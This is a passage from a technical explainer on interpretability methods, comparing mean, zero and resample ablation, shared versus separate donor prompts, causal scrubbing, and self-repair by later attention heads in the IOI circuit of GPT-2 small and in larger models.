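The first is that a mean can take the model off distribution, into states that never occurred in training. They picture a module whose activations form a cloud in two dimensions, with the mean outside the cloud. Training didn't directly constrain what later layers do with such a value, so the ablated model may perform worse or better than it should. The nesting depth of 0.25 is such a value, because no position in any program has that depth.

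By contrast, *Beyond Importance* (2026), a study of factual recall in GPT-2 small, calls mean ablation the standard way to "remove without distributional shock". It is comparing the mean with zero. The mean is usually closer than zero to the activations the component normally produces, but it can still lie outside their distribution.

Li and Janson raise a more basic difficulty, which is that components inside a network nearly determine one another. For most neurons, one could almost recover the activation from the other neurons in the same layer. Nearly any replacement is therefore off distribution when combined with the other activations. Even a donor's activation, which is ordinary on its own, almost never occurs alongside the rest of the clean prompt's activations.

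They find it more useful to separate two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the clean prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of other information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give later layers contradictory signals. If activations from a donor prompt make the model answer a different prompt, that is spoofing even if every activation stays in its normal range. An unusual value doesn't cause spoofing if later layers treat it exactly like the original.

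Li and Janson estimate the effects of deletion and spoofing by treating the damage from the best possible constant as an upper bound on deletion. On IOI, for the median component, that damage was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation and 17.7% of the damage under resampling. By this estimate, spoofing caused at least two thirds of the damage under mean ablation and at least four fifths under resampling. However, their loss measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, and it penalizes noise much as cross-entropy does. Some of the larger share attributed to spoofing under resampling may therefore come from noise.

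The second objection is that mean ablation can have unpredictable effects on measured performance. Suppose a model predicts a number, and its predictions rise when one module is set to its mean, even though the module does nothing useful on the data under study. If the predictions already tend to be too high on those data, mean ablation makes them worse and the module looks important. If they tend to be too low, it improves the model's score. Resample ablation avoids both errors because it keeps the module's values in the range that the model normally handles.

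The third objection is that a mean removes variation that the model may depend on. The developers illustrate this with a three-module model trained with dropout, which sometimes silenced modules. Normally the model computes its answer from M1 and M2. If M2 is silent, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well.

Suppose, for example, that M2 and M3 each output +1 or −1 to indicate the answer, and that the model uses M3 only when M2 outputs 0. The mean of M2 is 0. Under mean ablation, the model therefore uses M3 and still gets every answer right, so M2 appears to do nothing. Under resample ablation, M2 outputs the +1 or −1 from another prompt, the model uses that value instead of M3, and accuracy drops to 50%.

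The developers concede that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but it has a counterpart in GPT-2 small, where backup name movers take over when a researcher ablates the main ones. Mean ablation correctly shows that the model can do without M2, but only resampling detects that the model uses it, so whether the mean gives a wrong answer depends on which of the two a researcher wants to know. Li and Janson add that dropout encourages such redundancy, so a model that performs well with silent components may also be harder to divide into parts with distinct jobs.

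### The objection to donors

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation in the clean run with its activation from a donor sentence. This removes the original signal and also pushes the model towards the answer that fits the donor sentence. On a question with three possible answers, Miller and colleagues found that resampling reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random guessing would score a third.

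In an online discussion of Miller and colleagues' results, one reader asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resample ablation that takes less compute. Someone replied that resampling with one donor takes no more compute, since both methods replace one activation with another, and that a researcher might well prefer the mean because a donor biases the model towards a particular corrupted output. The questioner explained that they had meant a procedure that takes more compute, which runs the model on all the donors and averages the results, or E[f(x, y)] in the notation above. On this view, f(x, E[y]) and f(x, y) for a single donor are both estimates of that average that take less compute.

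A single donor and a mean can both be used to estimate the average result over donors. The single-donor estimate is correct on average but noisy, while the mean has no donor noise but is off by about ½ tr(HΣ). In the logit example, one donor misses the average logit difference by 4, and the average of 100 random donors still has a standard error of 0.4, whereas the mean gives the exact figure in one run. For accuracy, the mean gives 100% where the average over donors is 50%, and repeating the run doesn't reduce this error.

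The disagreement is over whether E[f(x, y)] is the right quantity to estimate. It is right for testing the claim that a component could take any of its usual values without harm. But a researcher who wants to know how the model performs without the component's information has no reason to average over runs in which the component supplies wrong information. Replacing the activation with its mean is an attempt to measure performance without that information, and using the best possible constant instead comes closer.

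### A defense of means

Gao and colleagues accept the standard that *Causal scrubbing* sets but defend falling short of it. *Causal scrubbing* requires that performance not suffer when irrelevant nodes take activations from random donors, or when two activations that an explanation treats as equivalent are swapped. Gao and colleagues' circuits pass the swapping test only on some tasks. For nodes outside a circuit, they use means, which they say is a weaker test than using random donors. In their early experiments, the random-donor test was much harder to satisfy.

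Random donors may cause difficulty because the pruned circuits are incomplete, with some deleted nodes carrying information that the task needs, or because noise from the deleted nodes accumulates. Suppose a thousand irrelevant nodes are resampled independently, and each adds a variance of 0.01 to the logit difference. Together they add a variance of 10, which is a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the noise is normally distributed, it reverses a logit difference of 3 in about 17% of runs. The early result does not distinguish between these explanations, and how much the noise accumulates depends on whether the nodes share a donor.

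Gao and colleagues answer each of the three objections:

- **Off-distribution values.** These matter only if the circuit depends on the nodes that the explanation calls irrelevant. Even then, leaving the range of plausible activations should harm performance much more often than help it.
- **Unpredictable effects.** These probably add variance and make circuits look worse on average. They seem unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.
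- **Lost variation.** Their check that deleting the circuit destroys performance makes this problem less likely, they say, without ruling it out.

The answers to concerns about off-distribution values and unpredictable effects are convincing for a circuit that someone proposed in advance, but weaker for one found by a search. Gao and colleagues' pruning algorithm tries many sets of nodes and keeps those that give a low loss with few nodes. If ablation helps by accident in one case out of a thousand, a search can find that case.

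*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* tested this with a nonsense task. The model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and continue the same sentence about a boy with "is". Pruning found circuits of about 30 nodes that did the task with over 95% accuracy, while the sensible version, in which the answer is "she" or "he", needed about 10. The experiment used zero ablation, so it is only indirect evidence about mean ablation. The replication's author later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with roughly 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name.

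The check for lost variation can miss a module that the intact model uses. In the three-module example, suppose pruning replaces M2 with its mean and returns M1 and M3 as the circuit. The check then ablates M1 and M3 and leaves M2 in place. If nothing can substitute for M1, performance collapses and the circuit passes, even though it omits M2. The check would reveal the mistake only if M2 could perform the task without M1.

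Pruning also changes the size of the logits. Gao and colleagues found that their pruned models were often badly calibrated, meaning their confidence did not match how often they were right. They therefore fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits before measuring the loss, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. The correction removes any uniform stretching that normalization causes when the stream gets shorter, so the reported loss does not show how large that stretching was.

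Their argument for mean ablation is strongest against resampling from matched donors, which would have missed the head that copies a variable's name. They claim less of an advantage over resampling from random donors. They write that mean ablation is not a perfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence will eventually require some variant of causal scrubbing.

### The measure decides which argument applies

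Miller and colleagues list several measures in use, including accuracy among the top few predictions, scores designed for a single task, and KL divergence, which compares all the ablated model's probabilities with those of the original model. The arguments above apply to some of these measures more than others.

Donor noise has little effect on the average logit difference, because donors that favor "John" and donors that favor "Mary" cancel, provided that the later layers are close to linear and the reference set contains both kinds. The second objection to means also weakens on IOI. A constant can directly favor one name, but the correct name changes from prompt to prompt, so this effect cancels too if the names are balanced. The three-module problem remains, because the switch from M2 to M3 happens inside the network before anyone computes a score.

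The logit difference can also fail to show that a donor has pushed the model towards a third answer, because it compares only two. Suppose an ablated model gives "Mary" a logit of 14.9 and "John" 12.1, and an ABC donor raises "Gary" to 15.5. The difference is still 2.8, so the donor looks harmless by that measure, but the model's top prediction is now "Gary". The error shows up in accuracy over the whole vocabulary, KL divergence and the full cross-entropy loss.

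When the metric is accuracy, the objection to donors applies fully, and so does the objection that a mean can push the model over a threshold. When the metric is a loss, resampling is the better test of whether a component's variation is irrelevant, because resampling irrelevant noise doesn't change the expected loss, while replacing it with its mean can lower that loss. The same noise is a disadvantage of resampling when measuring how much the component's information helps the model, because part of the measured damage comes from the donor. In either case, reporting the spread across donors as well as the average helps distinguish a model that gives a logit difference of 3 every time from one that alternates between 7 and −1.

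## Removing many components at once: shared or separate donor prompts

To test a circuit, a researcher overwrites everything outside it in a single run. The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which leaves 118 to ablate. The Mary and John prompt has 14 tokens, so ablating those heads at every position replaces 1,652 vectors. Under resample ablation, the researcher can take all the vectors from one donor prompt or draw a separate donor prompt for each component.

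The choice between shared and separate donor prompts matters because components' outputs are correlated. All components process the same prompt, and later ones take earlier ones' outputs as input. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) uses a shared donor. It runs the intact model on one corrupted input and replaces each ablated component's output with that component's output from this run, so the replacements fit together as they would on a real prompt. With separate donors, each replacement is realistic on its own, but usually no single prompt would produce the combination.

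### Variances and covariances

Let y₁, …, yₖ be the replacements for k components, each measured along one direction that later layers read. The variance of their sum is

Var(y₁ + … + yₖ) = Σᵢ Var(yᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)

With random donors and one fixed mean per component, the three procedures leave the following parts of this formula.

| Procedure | Variance of each replacement | Covariances between them |
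| --- | --- | --- |
| One shared donor | kept | kept |
| Separate donors | kept | 0 |
| Means | 0 | 0 |

Suppose head A writes +2s and head B writes −1.5s, where s is 1 or −1 equally often. Their variances are 4 and 2.25, and their covariance is −3. With a shared donor prompt, the two outputs add up to 0.5s, so the variance of the sum is 4 + 2.25 − 6 = 0.25. With separate donor prompts, the sum can be 3.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −3.5, and its variance is 6.25. With mean ablation, the sum is always 0.

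Now suppose that the kept circuit contributes a logit difference of 3 and that A and B add directly to it.

| Procedure | Possible logit differences | Accuracy | Average cross-entropy loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared donor | 3.5, 2.5 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Separate donors | 6.5, 3.5, 2.5, −0.5 | 75% | 0.27 |
| Means | 3 | 100% | 0.05 |

The average logit difference is 3 in every row because this example is linear. If the output f is nonlinear, the average can also differ between rows. The gap between resample ablation and mean ablation is ½ tr(HΣ) to second order, and using separate donors sets the entries of Σ that link different components to zero. If f depends only on A + B and has second derivative h, the gap is about 0.125h with a shared donor and 3.125h with separate donors.

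Separate donors do not always add noise. If B wrote +1.5s instead, a shared donor would give a variance of 12.25 and separate donors would still give 6.25. For k components with equal variance v and an average pairwise correlation ρ, a shared donor gives

kv · [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

and separate donors give kv. When k is large, even tiny correlations matter. The thousand irrelevant nodes in the earlier example, each with its own donor, added a total variance of 10 to the logit difference. With a shared donor and an average correlation of 0.01, the total would be about 110. With an average correlation of −0.0005, it would be about 5.

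### Name movers and negative name movers

The name movers and negative name movers in IOI are a real example of heads that write against each other. On a donor prompt about Anna and Paul in which Paul gives the drink, the name movers raise the logit of "Anna" and the negative name movers lower it. If both kinds of head take their outputs from this donor, much of the effect on "Anna" cancels. With separate donors, the name movers might raise "Anna" while the negative name movers lower some other name, and nothing offsets either change. A donor's name can then become the top prediction without the logit difference showing it, as with "Gary" earlier.

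The full IOI circuit includes both kinds of head, so researchers keep them when testing that circuit. They ablate both kinds together when testing a smaller circuit without them, or when removing the whole circuit to see whether the model fails at the task.

Ahmad and colleagues measured how strongly later heads oppose the name movers. They moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 by degrees from their clean values towards their values on a partner prompt with the two names exchanged. At each step they measured how much each of ten later heads contributed to the logit difference. Seven heads followed a straight line,

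contribution = own + γλ

where λ is 1 at the clean value and −1 at the partner's, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the name movers. All seven had a negative γ. For negative name mover 10.7 it was −0.886, about seven times the next largest in size. When the name movers lost their signal (λ = 0), the contribution of 10.7 therefore rose by about 0.89.

A shared donor prompt preserves this opposition, because head 10.7 produced its output in response to the name movers on that same prompt. Separate donor prompts combine head 10.7's output from one prompt with name-mover outputs from another.

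The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response with a fitted slope of −0.07 when 10.7 was free to respond. When Ahmad and colleagues overwrote 10.7 along with the name movers, the response became nearly straight and the slope was −0.27. Most of the name movers' influence on 11.10 passes through 10.7, which had masked it.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The effect that activation patching assigns to one component includes interaction terms, which depend on the state of other components. These terms grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and are negligible when the model is nearly affine (linear plus a constant) between them. When they are not negligible, adding up the effects of single ablations does not reliably predict the effect of ablating the whole group.

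Components that write in the same direction show the opposite pattern. In Gemma-2-9B-it, Ahmad and colleagues found two neurons that together account for 54% of the model's preference between "true" and "false" on their task. A donor from a balanced pool tends either to restore a neuron's signal or to reverse it, so a shared donor tends to restore both signals or reverse both. Separate donors restore one signal and reverse the other in about half the runs. The total signal then varies less, but the model receives a combination of signals that seldom occurs in normal use.

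### Correlations with the components that stay

Ablated components are correlated with the components the researcher keeps, as well as with one another. Sharing a donor does not preserve their correlation with the kept components. If the donor is random, its activations are independent of the clean prompt, so their covariance with the kept activations is zero whether the ablated components share a donor or have separate ones.

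A matched donor or a template mean preserves part of the link. Let y be an ablated activation, k a kept one and g, as before, what the researcher holds fixed. In the intact model,

Cov(y, k) = E[Cov(y, k | g)] + Cov(E[y | g], E[k | g])

The first term comes from differences between prompts within a template, and the second comes from differences between templates. Replacing y within its template removes the first term and keeps the second.

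Suppose y and k both equal t + n, where t depends on the template and n on the names. The values of t and n are independent, and each is 1 or −1 equally often.

| Value used for y | Variance of y | Covariance with k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean activation | 2 | 2 |
| Random donor | 2 | 0 |
| Donor from the same template | 2 | 1 |
| Template mean | 1 | 1 |
| Mean over all templates | 0 | 0 |

The same reasoning applies between two ablated components. If both carry t + n and are resampled from separate donor prompts that use the clean prompt's template, they still share t, so their covariance is 1 rather than 0. Using separate donors removes all of the covariance only if the donors have nothing in common.

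Li and Janson found that resampling did much more damage on IOI than on Greater-Than, a task in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year. Their Greater-Than dataset has a single template, so any two prompts differ only in the tokens for the subject and the year. Randomly paired IOI prompts can come from different templates, in which case most positions have different roles. Li and Janson conclude that resampling needs prompts that line up token by token. Such prompts are hard to construct for many ordinary behaviors. For instance, swapping the order of two instructions changes the token at most positions.

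### When clean and donor signals conflict

The residual stream adds up the signals without recording which head wrote them, so a kept head receives only the total. For example, name mover 9.9 attends to "Mary" because the four S-inhibition heads direct it away from "John". Suppose 9.9 attends only to these two names, and each S-inhibition head adds 1 to the gap between 9.9's attention scores for "Mary" and "John", which is otherwise zero. In the intact model the gap is 4, and 98% of the attention goes to "Mary".

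A researcher now keeps two S-inhibition heads and ablates the other two. An ABC donor has no repeated name, so it adds nothing, the gap is 2, and "Mary" gets 88% of the attention. An IOI donor with the names in the same order restores the full gap of 4. A donor with the order reversed contributes −2, which cancels the kept heads' contribution, so the attention splits evenly. If half of the IOI donors have each order, "Mary" gets 74% on average with a shared donor and 81% with separate ones. The average is higher with separate donors because they sometimes have opposite orders, in which case their contributions cancel and the gap stays at 2.

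Ablated components can affect kept ones but no longer respond to them. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* specifies that the kept part of the model runs forward on the clean prompt, with fixed replacements for the rest. In the earlier example, heads A and B together contribute 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 on a prompt with s = 1. If a researcher keeps A and ablates B, the contribution becomes 2 under a mean, and 0.5 or 3.5 under a random donor, which also averages 2. The circuit then scores 400% because the ablation has removed the head that normally offsets most of A's contribution.

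*Causal scrubbing* notes in its limitations that leaving out an inhibitory component, such as a negative name mover, can make the rest look better than it is. An incomplete explanation can then seem to account for all of the model's performance.

### How causal scrubbing assigns donors

Causal scrubbing starts from a diagram of what a researcher believes the model computes, with each step matched to a part of the model. The algorithm works backwards from the output. For each input the diagram treats as important, it samples a donor that gives the same value for that step. If a head supposedly checks whether a string begins with an open parenthesis, the donor must match the original string on that check but can otherwise differ. All the unimportant inputs to a step share one random donor.

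Suppose components R and S are unimportant inputs to step V, while X and Y are unimportant inputs to step Z. The researcher could use one donor prompt for all four components, one for R and S and another for X and Y, or a separate one for each. The developers regard all three options as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses, and use the second by default. More independent sampling makes the hypothesis more specific, because it allows more combinations of activations.

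They give two reasons for not sampling a separate donor for every component. The first is that the result would depend on how the researcher divides up the model. An attention layer with twelve heads can be treated as one component or as twelve, so the same computation could get one donor or twelve. A researcher could even split a head's output into n equal pieces and draw a donor for each. The replacement would then be an average over n donors, so as n grows, resample ablation would approach mean ablation although the model had not changed.

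The second reason is that the developers do not believe such combinations are harmless. They expect any part of a model to need some of the usual correlations among its inputs, but do not know exactly which ones. If a researcher sampled every component separately and the loss became very high, they would next propose that some components need to share a donor prompt.

Separate sampling can also make the estimated loss too low when the model's errors are correlated. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a noise term that the researcher splits into two parts. Sampling the parts independently makes the noise smaller than it is in the real model. If the parts are equal, the variance falls by half. The lower loss can then hide a mistake elsewhere in the explanation.

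The developers tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They measured how much of the loss each explanation recovered, with the intact model's loss at 100% and the loss with shuffled labels at 0%. Two partial explanations of how the model's heads do this task recovered 88% and 84%. An explanation that combined them recovered 72%, and testing it used up to 51 different strings in a single run, 42 of them for one head. The developers attribute the drop to the extra replacements, which often stack several layers deep. The drop shows that the combined explanation is incomplete, but the missing part could be either a component or a correlation between components.

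### The lemma and the maximum-entropy theorem

The appendix proves two results about the inputs the algorithm selects. Both are about the values in the researcher's diagram, such as whether a check passes, rather than the model's raw activations.

According to the lemma, the incoming values at every step of the diagram occur together as often as they do on ordinary inputs. Suppose the last step combines two checks on a string. On ordinary strings, both pass 30% of the time, both fail 60% of the time, and they disagree 10% of the time. Causal scrubbing takes the two results from different donor strings, but the percentages stay the same because the algorithm chooses both donors to agree with one reference string.

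Many ways of choosing donors would satisfy the lemma, such as preferring pairs of donors with the same length. According to the theorem, causal scrubbing produces the highest-entropy (most random) joint distribution of inputs that satisfies the lemma. The donors therefore have no relationship to each other beyond what the diagram requires.

The theorem does not determine which unimportant components should share a donor. Its proof starts from a diagram in which the researcher has already included and grouped them, and a different grouping gives a different maximum. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that later layers will process the resulting mixture of activations as they would normal activations.

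### Cancellation across examples

Causal scrubbing usually compares the average loss before and after resampling. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows that a false explanation can pass this test if resampling lowers the loss on some examples and raises it equally on others.

In the simplest case, the correct answer is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The model always returns the first bit. The proposed explanation is that it returns the second bit, so donor prompts have to match the original prompt only in the second bit.

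| Input | Correct answer | Model's answer | Original loss | Average loss after resampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average loss is 0.5 both times, so the wrong explanation appears to recover all of the performance. This model does no better than random answers, but the model in the second example does. It adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is 1 or −1, and its answer is always 2 too high. The false explanation is that it ignores the last entry. After resampling, the error is 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest, so the average is still 2. Random labels give an average error of 6. Squared error would have shown that the explanation is wrong, because it rises from 4 to 6 after resampling.

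The proposed remedy is to look at the loss on each example. In the sum task, the average error is 1 when the true last entry is 1 and 3 when it is −1, while the intact model's error is 2 in both cases. Redwood Research, which developed causal scrubbing, had also begun to examine per-example losses. Averaging over one example's donors can still hide large increases and decreases, so the loss for each donor is worth keeping too.

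Readers discussing these results suggested averaging the absolute change in loss, or comparing the two models' outputs with KL divergence. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* computes the KL divergence for each pair of clean and corrupted inputs, then reports the maximum or a high percentile. KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different pairs cannot cancel. One of causal scrubbing's developers objected that such measures also require an explanation to reproduce random interference that has no effect on average performance. Another participant replied that a mechanism with no average effect on one dataset may matter on another. That reply is persuasive if the aim is to predict behavior on new data, but less so if it is only to explain an average loss.

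None of these measures detects components that cancel within a single run. If two components each contribute sin(x) and a third contributes −sin(x), a circuit with only one of the first two reproduces the output exactly on every input.

### Choosing and reporting donor sharing

Miller and colleagues compared ablation methods on six points, but donor sharing is not one of them. A paper can therefore report all six without specifying whether the removed components shared a donor prompt. The following procedure settles that question.

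1. **Start with one shared donor for everything outside the circuit.** This preserves the usual correlations among the ablated components, and the result does not depend on how the researcher divides the model. Use separate donors to test the stronger claim that those correlations do not matter either.
2. **Fix the groups before looking at scores.** If some components share a donor and others do not, list the groups. State whether a donor supplies all token positions and layers, and whether a component sends the same replacement to every later component that reads it.
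3. **Describe how the donors relate to the clean prompt.** Two "separate" donors from one template still have that template in common.
4. **Run both versions on the same clean prompts.** A researcher can store every component's activations for a batch of prompts, then shuffle them across the batch, with one shuffle for all components or a new shuffle for each. For random donors within a template, do this template by template. A difference between the two results means that correlations within the ablated set affect the score, and components that write against each other are the first place to look.
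5. **Use several donors for each clean prompt and keep the individual results.** Report the worst cases as well as the average and the spread, and state whether different clean prompts reused the same donors.

"Causal Scrubbing" suggests a more demanding version of the fourth step, in which an opponent may add restrictions to the explanation, such as requiring two components to share a donor prompt. If such a restriction changes the score considerably, the original explanation left out an important correlation. The paper does not solve the problem of combining two explanations that divide the model in incompatible ways.

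## Measuring how much a single component matters

Mean and resample ablation can give a head different scores even when it is the only one ablated and there are no others to share a donor with. Both scores can also be too low, because later heads may make up for the ablated one.

### Scoring one head

With L as the measure, such as the logit difference, the score of a head on clean prompt x with replacement ã is

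score(x, ã) = L(M(x)) − L(M(x; do(a = ã)))

A positive score means that the model does worse without the head. For name mover 9.9 the steps are:

1. Run the model on a clean IOI prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Get the replacement. For mean ablation, average the head's output over ABC prompts with the same template. For resample ablation, run the model on one donor prompt and save the head's output.
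3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the head's output, let the later layers recompute, and subtract the new logit difference from the old one.
4. Under resample ablation, repeat steps 2 and 3 with more donors.
5. Repeat on other clean prompts. Report the average score and its standard error. Under resample ablation, report the spread across donors separately from the spread across clean prompts.

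Suppose the true scores of different prompts have standard deviation σₚ, and the scores of one prompt under different donors have standard deviation σ_d. With N prompts and K fresh donors for each,

standard error = √(σₚ²/N + σ_d²/(NK))

Suppose the measured effect has a standard deviation of σₚ = 1 across prompts and σ_d = 4 across donors for a given prompt, and the budget is 1,000 resampled runs. The standard error of the average is 0.16 with 100 prompts and ten donors each, but 0.13 with 1,000 prompts and one donor each. One donor per prompt is more precise, but the researcher needs at least two per prompt to measure the spread across donors. Mean ablation uses no donors, so its standard error has only the σₚ term.

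### Deriving the dose scale

The true-or-false scale that Ahmad and colleagues use puts all of these replacements on one line. They call a position on it a dose. As before, m is the midpoint between the activations on the clean prompt and its matched partner, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the clean one. The clean activation is therefore m − Δ/2 and the partner's is m + Δ/2. The straight line that places these at doses of 1 and −1 is

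a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Setting a(λ) equal to a written-in value v and solving for λ gives

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint m is 3, and the difference Δ is 1 − 5 = −4. On a scale where the true statement's activation is at 1 and its partner's is at −1, zero is at 2 × 3/(−4) = −1.5. If 60% of the reference statements are true, and the neuron has activation 5 on every true one and 1 on every false one, the mean activation is 3.4, which is at 0.2 on the scale. Resampling from a random donor with activation 2 gives −0.5, and resampling from the matched partner gives −1.

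When the false statement is the clean prompt, Δ changes sign and so does the dose of every fixed value. Zero is now at 1.5, so it strengthens the correct signal. The score is the margin of the correct answer over the wrong one. The table shows the effect on this score if each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false".

| Value written in | Dose, true statement | Change in margin | Dose, false statement | Change in margin | Average change |
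| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Mean of 3.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1 |
| Random donor with 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Matched partner | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

A researcher who tested only true statements would conclude that zero ablation does three times as much damage as mean ablation. Averaged over the true and false statements, zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from a random donor do equal damage, because a fixed value that helps one prompt hurts the other by the same amount. Resampling from the matched partner does twice as much damage because it reverses the signal on both prompts. That factor of two comes from the choice of donor and doesn't mean the neuron is more important.

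All of this assumes that the output responds linearly. If it does, and the test set is balanced, zero, mean and random-donor ablation give the same result on average. A difference too large to be chance indicates an unbalanced test set or a nonlinear response.

### Do later components respond linearly?

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They prompted each model to classify statements as true or false. They took true statements from a public set of facts and made a false version of each by replacing its answer with another of the same type. They kept only the pairs in which the model classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

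They first used the weights alone to pick candidate components whose output raises or lowers the logits of words about truth and falsity. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Swapping them to their partner values removed 53 to 57% of the model's combined margin on a true and a false statement.

They then set the core neurons to a series of doses. At each dose, they measured each later component's contribution by giving it the activation it has on the partner statement and recording how much the margin fell. The partner run had its core neurons at the mirror-image dose, so the two runs were always equally far from the midpoint. They fitted the same kind of line as for the IOI heads in the previous section, with slope γ, using doses of 1, 0 and −1.

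The core neurons could influence 81 of the candidate components, and 68 of those had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, meaning they contribute more to the correct answer as the core signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. The other 16, which they call relays, had positive slopes and pass the core signal on. The ratio of 52 to 16 applies only to components selected for their truth vocabulary.

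The figure of 68 counts components that respond, whether or not they respond linearly. The evidence for linearity comes from doses of ½ and −½, which Ahmad and colleagues tested after fixing the fits. The fitted lines predicted those results with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, where 1 is perfect. The paper acknowledges that a gentle curve might have predicted them just as well, because these doses lie between the ones used for fitting. Beyond −1, the responses flattened and the lines no longer fit.

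Some counterweights already work against the correct answer in the intact model. One Gemma neuron, for example, contributed −2.1 to the combined margin there. Its contribution rose steadily as the core signal weakened, crossed zero, and reached +3.9 once the core signal was far past reversal. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would see a neuron that seemed to compensate for the ablation.

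### Where means and donors land

Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that mean ablation gives to individual pairs. With a balanced reference set, the average dose is close to 0, but doses for single pairs can be as large as 5.1 in absolute value. The IOI name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have the same role in the same circuit, and their median doses were similar (0.03 and 0.00), but 40% of pairs fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 9.6, compared with 8% for 9.9.

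Large doses arise when a pair's two activations are close together. If the neuron in the example had an activation of 3.2 on the true statement and 2.8 on its partner, the mean of 3.4 would be a dose of 2 but only 0.2 away from the clean activation. A large dose on such a pair may therefore be a small disturbance, so the share of pairs outside the range probably overstates the harm.

In resample ablation, donors from a balanced set tend to restore the signal or reverse it, so their doses should be near 1 or −1. If every dose were exactly 1 or −1, the variance would be 1. Ahmad and colleagues measured variances of 1.35 to 2.48 across the core neurons, so activations also vary a good deal within each of the two groups of donors.

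The linear law predicts that a later component then moves along its fitted line to the donor's dose, and that its contribution varies between donors by |γ| times the standard deviation of the dose. If this holds, much of the apparent noise under resampling is a predictable response to which donor the researcher drew. The paper reports where mean ablation lands on IOI but gives no matching measurement for random donors.

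### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking that they had not missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had found at once with template means and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated their path patching experiment with the name movers still ablated, using matched ABC donors to find heads that now wrote directly to the logits. They called the eight heads with the largest effects backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. One mostly attends to and copies the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John". Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this.

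Self-repair of this kind affects a component's ablation score because the score measures the total effect, including every change in later components. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference, and ablating it causes later heads to contribute 1.5 more. The head's score is then 0.5, so a researcher ranking heads by score would place it far too low.

Self-repair appears under both kinds of replacement. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that layers of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model compensate for one another. According to Ahmad and colleagues, that study resampled from prompts for the same task. Rushing and Nanda (2024) resampled from general text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They traced the effect partly to layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream when ablation shrinks it, and partly to a few neurons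 in late layers that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is ablated.

Self-repair appears with both mean ablation and resample ablation, so averaging alone is unlikely to cause it. The three studies differ in model, task and the size of the part removed, as well as in ablation method, so comparing them can't show how much self-repair each method causes.

The linear law does give an estimate. If a later component has slope γ, moving the earlier one from its clean dose of 1 to a dose of λ changes the later one's contribution by

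−γ(1 − λ)

For negative name mover 10.7, γ is −0.886. A mean over ABC prompts favors neither name, so its dose should be near 0 and the repair should be about 0.89. The partner prompt with the two names swapped has a dose of −1, so the repair is about 1.77. A matched partner can therefore double the repair as well as the damage.

### One rule or several causes?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, which is that later components always respond to an earlier component in proportion to its signal. On this account, ablation only makes the response visible, and no component has to detect the damage or switch on.

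On IOI, the seven heads that followed the law, out of ten that could respond to the name movers, are all counterweights.

| Head | Role | Slope γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | backup name mover | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.018 |

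If these contributions were additive, which they may not be, 10.7 would supply about 70% of the repair and the five backup heads about a quarter. Most of the repair would then come from a head that stops lowering the logit of "Mary", rather than from backup heads that start raising it. This fits the earlier finding in *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) that 10.7 lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. It therefore suppresses "Mary" less when the name movers raise that logit less.

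Of the other three heads, backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. Negative name mover 11.10 had the curved response described earlier.

The evidence against a switch is fairly good within the range tested. A head that responded only once the name movers' signal disappeared would stay flat and then jump, but these heads change steadily from the clean dose onward. The weights also offer some support. In the four larger models, components whose input weights line up with the core neurons' output tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But this alignment correlates about as strongly with a component's effect in the intact model, so it isn't specific to the slope.

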